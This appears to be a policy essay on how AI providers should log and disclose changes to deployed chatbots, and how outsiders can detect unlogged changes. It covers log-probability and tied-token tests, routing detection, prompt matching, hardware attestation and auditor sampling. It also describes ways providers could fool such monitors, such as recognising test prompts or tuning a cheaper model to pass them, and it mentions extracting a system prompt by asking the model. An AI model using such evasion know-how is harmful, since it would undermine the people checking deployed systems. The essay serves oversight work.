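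The SEC originally proposed requiring companies to give 30 days' notice before each material change. Many companies objected that its definition of a material change was too broad and would produce too many notices. The SEC dropped the advance notices and let each company write its own reasonable criteria for what counts as material. SEC staff can review those criteria. An AI regulator that demanded advance notice of every prompt edit would almost certainly meet the same objection. The objection would be stronger in that case, because chatbot providers change their products more often than exchanges rebuild trading systems.

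The schedule for faults is a better model for chatbots. When an exchange has a disruption, a breach of its rules or an intrusion, it must notify the SEC immediately and send a written notice within 24 hours. That notice must identify the affected systems, but other details are due only if they are available. The exchange then sends regular updates and, if the matter is still open after 30 days, an interim report. A final report follows within five business days after the investigation ends. For disruptions and intrusions with little or no impact, the exchange keeps records and sends the SEC a summary each quarter.

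The window for reporting a fault starts when a responsible manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. To stop companies from benefiting from not knowing about faults, Regulation SCI also requires exchanges to monitor their systems, name the responsible managers and have procedures for alerting them quickly. A rule for AI providers would need similar duties. Otherwise, a support team could collect hundreds of complaints about a fault without starting the window, because nobody had told a responsible manager.

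### A 24-hour window for website certificates

A reporting window can be much shorter when software does the reporting. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a *certificate*, a digital file used to verify its identity. If a company issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets anyone look for such mistakes.

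When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp that commits the log to adding the certificate within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), the technical standard for the system, explains that anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't provide that proof, this is evidence that it isn't working properly.

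The usual maximum delay is 24 hours. The mailing-list discussion *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* includes an argument that the delay could fall to seconds if certificate issuers used several cheap, unreliable logs at once, because the others would take over when one failed. If that is right, much of the 24 hours is there to make a single log dependable.

Even this precise deadline has caused disputes about what must happen by then. *Maximum Merge Delay*, a mailing-list post, points out that the standard isn't entirely consistent. At a minimum, the log must sign a summary of its contents that includes the certificate. Ideally, it would also publish that summary, but the standard doesn't clearly require this by the deadline.

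Another post, *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, describes an apparent breach of the Chrome browser's rule that logs must add certificates in time. It argues that a signed summary implying the log had been late was sufficient proof, even though the poster had no signed timestamp.

An AI rule should therefore count a change as disclosed only when outsiders can read the entry. If the rule only required the provider to "log" a change within 24 hours, the provider could save an entry on its own computers and publish it a month later.

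The comparison has limits, because a certificate is a finished file that a log can store as it is. Software can just as easily record a new prompt's version number, hash and start time, but not why someone wrote the prompt or how well it works. The provider can therefore publish the details software records almost immediately and the rest later. If its responses also carry a configuration number, a customer who receives a number that is still missing from the log after 24 hours would have evidence that the entry is late.

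### What can go wrong with a short window

With a short reporting window, providers will file entries before they have finished testing. If a rule demanded complete test results within a day, providers would have a reason to run small tests that finish quickly. The first entry should instead contain what the provider already knows, including the results of any tests it ran before release, and list the results still to come.

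Providers also need to be able to correct an early entry without admitting an offence. California and New York let developers amend incident reports when they learn more. Their bans on misleading claims about catastrophic risk also exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without similar protection for change logs, company lawyers would probably reduce each early entry to a sentence too vague to be wrong.

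Short windows also create more follow-up notices. If a provider makes 100 changes that it eventually reverses, with the same 10-day average lifetime, a 1-day window leaves about 90 still live at disclosure. Each of those needs a second notice when it ends, for a total of about 190. With a 15-day window, one notice covers both the start and end of most changes, and the total is about 122. The provider can limit the extra alerts by adding the end date to the existing entry and notifying only people who follow that entry.

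Long reporting windows can also let a provider leave out changes it has already reversed. A provider that reports monthly might compare its system on the first and last days of the month and list the differences. Claude Code's length limit would not appear in that list, because Anthropic added and removed it within the same month. The rule has to require an entry for every change that reached users, even if the provider has since reversed it.

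The risk to safeguards comes mainly from public notice in advance. If a provider announces when it will change a classifier, attackers can prepare for the date it loosens or use the old version until it tightens. Regulation SCI handles a similar risk by letting an exchange delay telling its members about an intrusion when the news would probably compromise security or an investigation. The exchange must record its reasons and still notify the SEC immediately.

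### Matching the deadline to the change

Advance notice is most useful when the reader has something to prepare. A bank with a product built on a provider's model may need several days to rerun its own tests before the provider changes how requests are routed. A regulator may want to check the risk assessment before a model gets a powerful new tool. For most prompt edits, nobody needs to prepare, and a waiting period would delay improvements. For example, some users' screens appeared frozen before Anthropic lowered the default effort, and a compulsory week's notice would have made them wait longer for the change.

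For most changes, it is better to publish a short entry at release and add detail later. Periodic summaries suit routine changes that fit a class approved in advance. With a weekly summary and the same assumed lifetimes, the provider would have reversed about 28% of changes by the time it published them. That is acceptable for changes that have passed agreed tests, but not for a weakened safeguard.

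The lengths in the table below are judgements based on these precedents and the Claude Code cases. Better data on how long changes last could justify different lengths.

| Type of change | First notice | Later detail |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, wider permissions or weaker safeguard | To the regulator before release; to the public at release | Remaining test results within 15 days |
| Planned change to the weights or routing behind an API | To deployers a week before release; to the public at release | Remaining test results within 15 days |
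| Ordinary change to prompts, retrieval, context handling or compute budgets | Public entry within 24 hours of release | Remaining test results within 15 days |
| Change in an approved class, or continuous training of a router | Weekly summary | Only if later tests find a significant effect |
| Emergency patch | Short public entry within 24 hours of release | Details of the attack once every host has the fix |
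| Unintended fault, or a change by a supplier | Within 3 days of having good reason to believe it has happened | Updates at least every four weeks until the provider resolves it |

If a change belongs in more than one row, the provider should normally follow the earliest deadline. An emergency patch is the exception, because having to give notice first could leave an attack working for longer.

Under this schedule, Anthropic would have disclosed the lower effort setting by 5 March and the length limit by 17 April, three days before removing it. It would have reported the new handling of idle sessions by 27 March, two weeks before it fixed the bug.

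## Checking from outside whether the log is complete

Outsiders who suspect that a log entry is false have a claim to test, but they need another way to notice a change that the provider never logged. They can watch for changes in the system's answers, or someone they trust can inspect the system from inside. Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates Scorecard* measures how much providers currently do to make these checks possible.

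### What the Scorecard found

The Scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run other developers' models. It has 29 questions for providers, on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts. One person scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree.

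The providers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest with 8. The totals are less informative than the answers to particular questions.

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to fix the exact version | 5 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in an existing version | 4 in the paper's text, 3 in its score for this question (C2) |
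| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, partly |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

The zero in the last row is the most serious problem for anyone checking a log. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider writes that name itself, so a customer can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the response match the ones in the safety report.

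Even an accurate name may not show which version of a model was tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. DeepSeek announced those changes, but a test result labelled only "deepseek-chat" could have come from any of those releases.

API results may also differ from the behaviour of the chatbot that most people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports this problem for benchmark scores, and cites earlier work in which identical prompts got different answers from plain API calls and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. Personalisation explained the difference in that work. An auditor who monitors only the API may therefore miss changes to the chatbot, or blame the provider for a difference that comes from the user's history.

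The Scorecard measures what providers disclose, not the prompts, classifiers or routing themselves, so it can't show how many changes they leave out. A provider could get all 37 points and still replace classifiers without telling anyone, and a low score isn't evidence that a provider has hidden anything.

### How to detect a change from the answers

Outsiders can detect some unlogged changes by asking a system the same questions repeatedly. The usual method has five steps:

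1. Choose a fixed set of prompts.
2. Send each prompt several times, since answers vary by chance, and store the answers.
3. Do the same again later and measure how much the two collections differ.
4. Work out how large a difference chance would produce. A *permutation test* does this by mixing the two collections, splitting them at random and measuring the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 random splits differ as much as the real collections, the chance of seeing such a difference without a change is about 1%.
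5. Set the alarm threshold according to the number of tests. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 tests a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each model. With a rate of 0.01%, it would produce about one.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated several kinds of API audit as one statistical problem, that of deciding whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. In later comparisons, researchers ran its test with 25 prompts and 50-token answers. Running it hourly at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices would cost $146 a year per model, which is affordable for one model but expensive for a regulator watching hundreds.

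Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost to $0.14 a year. Some APIs return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. These show changes that don't appear in the text. If the probability of "The" rises from 60% to 63%, the model will usually print the same word, but its log probability moves from −0.51 to −0.46.

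The test repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It averages each token's log probability separately for the old and new samples, then averages the differences across tokens. For example, if "The" moves by 0.05 and "A" moves by 0.15, the result is 0.10. The numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, so a permutation test is still needed.

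Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Log probabilities scored 0.915, repeated algebra questions 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. The margins of error for the top two overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over algebra questions is their lower price, since the algebra questions would cost $332 a year. The log probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it was much weaker when the fine-tuning trained only a small number of added weights.

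They then monitored 189 *endpoints* hourly for over four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. They found 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so they probably missed many small changes.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked some companies about earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The results are good evidence that outputs shifted, but they don't show how many of the shifts came from changes that a log should have included. In one case, on the host Chutes, the words changed while the probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer.

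Providers can make this test more expensive or impossible. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which prevents one-token tests there. OpenAI may have had an unrelated reason, but a monitoring scheme that depends on an optional feature can suddenly stop working.

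### Tests that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model through an API that returns only text. The method sets the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses each token (a word or part of a word), to zero. The model should then always choose the most likely token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the answers appears.

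To find such prompts, the tester sends many short ones three times each and keeps any that get different answers. The tester samples the chosen prompts 50 times as a baseline, then samples them again at each check.

Suppose two tokens each appear half the time. After 50 samples, the tester has almost certainly seen both. At the next check, three samples from an unchanged model will all be the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. A tester who treated a missing token as proof of a change would get a false alarm in one check out of four. With ten samples, the rate falls to about 0.2%. The researchers kept to three samples to save money, but averaged the results over five prompts and, in live monitoring, counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

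In laboratory tests, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale and cost $2.20 a year, while the best version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found persistent changes on eight. The changelog of the host Together AI directly confirmed one of these changes, showing that Together had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Logs and monitoring should work together in this way, with the monitor detecting a change and the log recording the reason for it.

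Most of the endpoints were cheap, so these results are weak evidence of how often companies change their flagship models. The method also fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking the model's identity from the summaries of reasoning that some providers show instead.

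### When only some requests go to another model

Routing is harder to detect than a full replacement because most of the answers still come from the expected model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that secretly serve a cheaper model than they advertise. The text classifiers they trained to distinguish ordinary models from copies with lower-precision weights were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Model Equality Testing could detect some full replacements, but when only 20% of answers came from the lower-precision copy, it flagged a replacement about as often as it would have with none.

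Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, got better results by asking for random numbers. Models are bad at being random, and different models are bad at it in different ways. If one model almost never produces a certain kind of sequence and another often does, a single such answer is strong evidence that the second model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues call this a *tell*. The number of queries needed is approximately:

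ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the routing, ε is the share of requests that go to the other model, and q is the share of that model's answers that are tells. If 10% of requests go elsewhere, half of those answers are tells, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing the routing, the tester needs 3.0 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5), or 60 queries. The formula works only if the expected model almost never produces a tell itself.

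In simulations using real answers from 17 commercial and open models, a test with 80 queries detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. But these figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because the two models' answers were too similar. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, so safety fallbacks such as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 may well be among the hardest cases to detect.

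A more basic problem is that the method relies on routing being random. A biology classifier will never send a request for random numbers to another model, however many times the tester repeats it.

A provider could also try to cheat, for example by recognising test prompts and answering them with the advertised model. *KBF* (2026) notes that a cheaper model can be fine-tuned to pass such tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which investigated unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing Model Equality Testing doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

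Two new methods could make it easier to detect changes that don't alter the model's weights. *FLIPS* (2026) tries to distinguish different set-ups of the same model, which is harder than distinguishing different models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for changed settings as well as replaced models, using 16 models from 10 families.

### What the tests miss

Running these tests on Anthropic's API would not have detected the three Claude Code changes of spring 2026, because those changes affected only the products built on the API. A one-token reply to "x" also can't show that a product deletes earlier reasoning from long sessions. An auditor would need to test each product separately, with tests long enough for the fault to appear.

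Outside checks can also miss classifiers for rare subjects. If an auditor had sent 10,000 typical prompts to Fable 5 at launch, about three would have triggered its hidden safeguard, based on Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. The auditor would not have noticed three slightly worse answers amid the ordinary variation in the other 9,997.

An auditor can write test prompts for the subjects where a change might matter. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) uses this design to compare 100 set-ups of one small model. Half of them have an extra sentence in the system prompt telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. The test includes 100 questions that ask for recommendations and 100 factual questions that the sentence should hardly affect. An auditor who asked only the factual questions would probably miss the edit. In practice, an auditor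 has to guess which subjects to cover, because the log doesn't show which ones an unlogged change might affect.

Routing by account is difficult to check for a different reason. An auditor sees only what their own accounts receive. If a provider tests a new prompt on a random 1% of users, an auditor with one account has a 1% chance of seeing it. With 100 accounts the chance is 63%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. More accounts don't help if the provider chooses the group by a characteristic that the auditor's accounts lack, such as a history of suspicious activity.

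Users can measure how long answers take, but the count of reasoning tokens comes from the provider, so compute budgets may be harder to monitor than they seem. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a check for providers that inflate the number of tokens they bill for. The check uses 20 questions by default. To detect the opposite problem, a reduced budget, an auditor would track reasoning length on a fixed set of hard tasks.

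When a test raises an alarm, it usually can't identify the component responsible. New weights, an edited system prompt and a different type of processor can all shift the same probabilities. A dishonest provider can therefore blame every unexplained alarm on hardware, which the log doesn't cover. The rule should require providers to explain any confirmed alarm to an auditor, with records that show what changed at the time, even if the cause was a new processor.

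### Is the published prompt the one in use?

For system prompts, an outsider can test the more specific claim that a service is using a known prompt. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* introduced a method for this called Prompt Detective, and *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes how it works. The tester asks the service a set of questions several times each, and does the same with the same model running the known prompt. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tester averages the lists in each group, measures how similar the two averages are, and uses a permutation test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

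This would be a useful check on a provider that publishes its prompts, but the tester needs to run the same model with the published prompt, usually through an API. The chatbot may also have tools, memory and filters that the API version lacks. Any of these could cause a difference in answers, so a difference would justify asking the provider about it but wouldn't prove that the published prompt is false. Matching answers are also limited evidence, because a hidden line about one politician would have no effect on questions about cooking.

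Another approach is to persuade the model to reveal its prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) recovered a version of Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt that had a similarity score of 0.89 with the one xAI had published. This score shows that the two texts are broadly alike, but it can't rule out that the published prompt is missing lines, as Grok's was in July 2025.

### Proof from the hardware

A provider that wants outsiders to believe its log could use a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that protects the software and data inside from interference, even by the company running the machine. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the log. This means the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead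 of the provider's description of its system.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost of this protection for a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one Nvidia H100 processor:

| Measurement | Without protection | With protection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
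| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The last row is the most relevant to a provider's costs, because commercial services handle many requests at once and charge by the token. A 3% loss is small, but the experiment did not test running a model across many processors, as the largest models require.

Attestation covers only what the hardware has measured, so it would not detect a change to a classifier on another machine. A router outside the protected area could send some requests to an unprotected model, so customers would need an attestation with every response. Search results come from outside the system and change constantly, so attestation can confirm the search software and its settings but not what the search will return.

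If attestation covered the whole configuration, it could also reveal missing log entries. A signed hash in every response would serve the same purpose as a configuration number but would be much harder to fake. If evaluators also gave the hash of the system they tested, people could link a response to a safety evaluation, which none of the nine providers makes possible now.

Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer could in theory replace trust in the manufacturer, but one system that generates them is far too slow for a chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues note in their log-probability study that it takes several minutes per answer, even for a model with only 13 billion weights.

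### Auditors with access to records

Without special hardware, the best way to check that the log is complete is to give an auditor access to the provider's release records. The auditor should choose releases at random and look for the matching log entries, because starting from the log would test only the entries that exist.

Suppose a provider makes 1,040 changes in a year and leaves 52 of them, or 5%, out of its log. An auditor who checks 60 releases at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one omission. If the provider leaves out only 10 changes, the chance falls to about 45%. A small sample is therefore likely to catch a careless provider but may miss one that hides a few important changes. The auditor should check every release that affects a safety classifier or tool permissions, and sample the rest.

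Release records can also omit unapproved changes, such as the Grok edit of May 2025. An auditor can guard against this with unannounced checks that compare the running system with the last recorded release.

Illinois will require audits of AI companies from 2028, and California plans a registry of auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. How much these plans help with checking a change log depends on what the auditors and evaluators can see. Someone who tests a model only before its release won't learn of a prompt edit made a month later, but an embedded evaluator with permanent access to release records could check the log every week.

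### Terms of service that restrict testing

Testing from outside may breach a provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in some way, but only Cohere does so explicitly, by forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader rules against using their services to build competing products. Those rules could plausibly cover some benchmarking, depending on how a company or court reads them. Among hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

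Only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have no such restrictions, and none of them scored above average on the Scorecard. Cohere, which has them, has the second-highest score. A provider can therefore publish a lot about its models while limiting what others may find out for themselves.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that the danger is real, citing Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a rule about competing products. They say press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. This is weak evidence of a threat to independent auditors. OpenAI is a direct competitor, and one of the two articles they cite has a headline about a different issue, the unauthorised use of Claude by other companies' software. An academic who depends on a provider's API might still avoid a test that could get their account closed.

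They propose a legal *safe harbour* for people who test systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, a tester might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

If testers had to give notice before a test, a provider could treat their accounts differently, so they should give notice afterwards. A strict ban on testing for commercial purposes would exclude citation trackers such as Promptwatch, and might exclude a bank that wants to test the model it pays for. A ban on using the results to train a competing model would protect providers more precisely.

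The safe harbour also needs to cover tests of safety classifiers. To check whether a provider has loosened a biology classifier, an auditor has to send requests that the old version blocked, and those are the requests most likely to get an account suspended. If anyone were allowed to send them, attackers could claim to be auditing, so approved auditors could register their accounts with a regulator. The regulator would keep the list from the provider unless the provider suspended a registered account.

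### Which check suits which component

| Component | Check from outside | What it can miss | Check from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Log probabilities, or prompts with tied answers | Whether the cause was new weights or new hardware | Attested hash of the weights |
| System prompt | Compare answers with those from the published prompt | Lines about subjects that the test doesn't cover | Hash of the prompt in use |
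| Safety classifier | Repeat requests that the old version blocked or allowed | Rare subjects, and harmful requests that testers may not send | Run both versions on the same private test set |
| Routing and fallback | Requests for random numbers, and the model name in each response | Routing by subject or account, and closely related models | Records of which model answered each request |
| Retrieval | Track search queries and cited websites | Whether the provider or a supplier made the change | Search settings and supplier records |
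| Tool access | Set tasks that require each tool | Permissions that differ between accounts | List of tools and permissions in each release |
| Compute budget | Track reasoning length and response time on fixed tasks | Small changes, and false token counts | Default settings in each release |
| Context handling | Long conversations that refer back to earlier details | Faults that need unusual conditions, such as an idle hour | Compare stored conversations with what the model received |
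| Tokenizer and sampling | Count the tokens billed for a fixed text, and look for malformed answers | Faults that affect very few sessions | Attested hash of the software |
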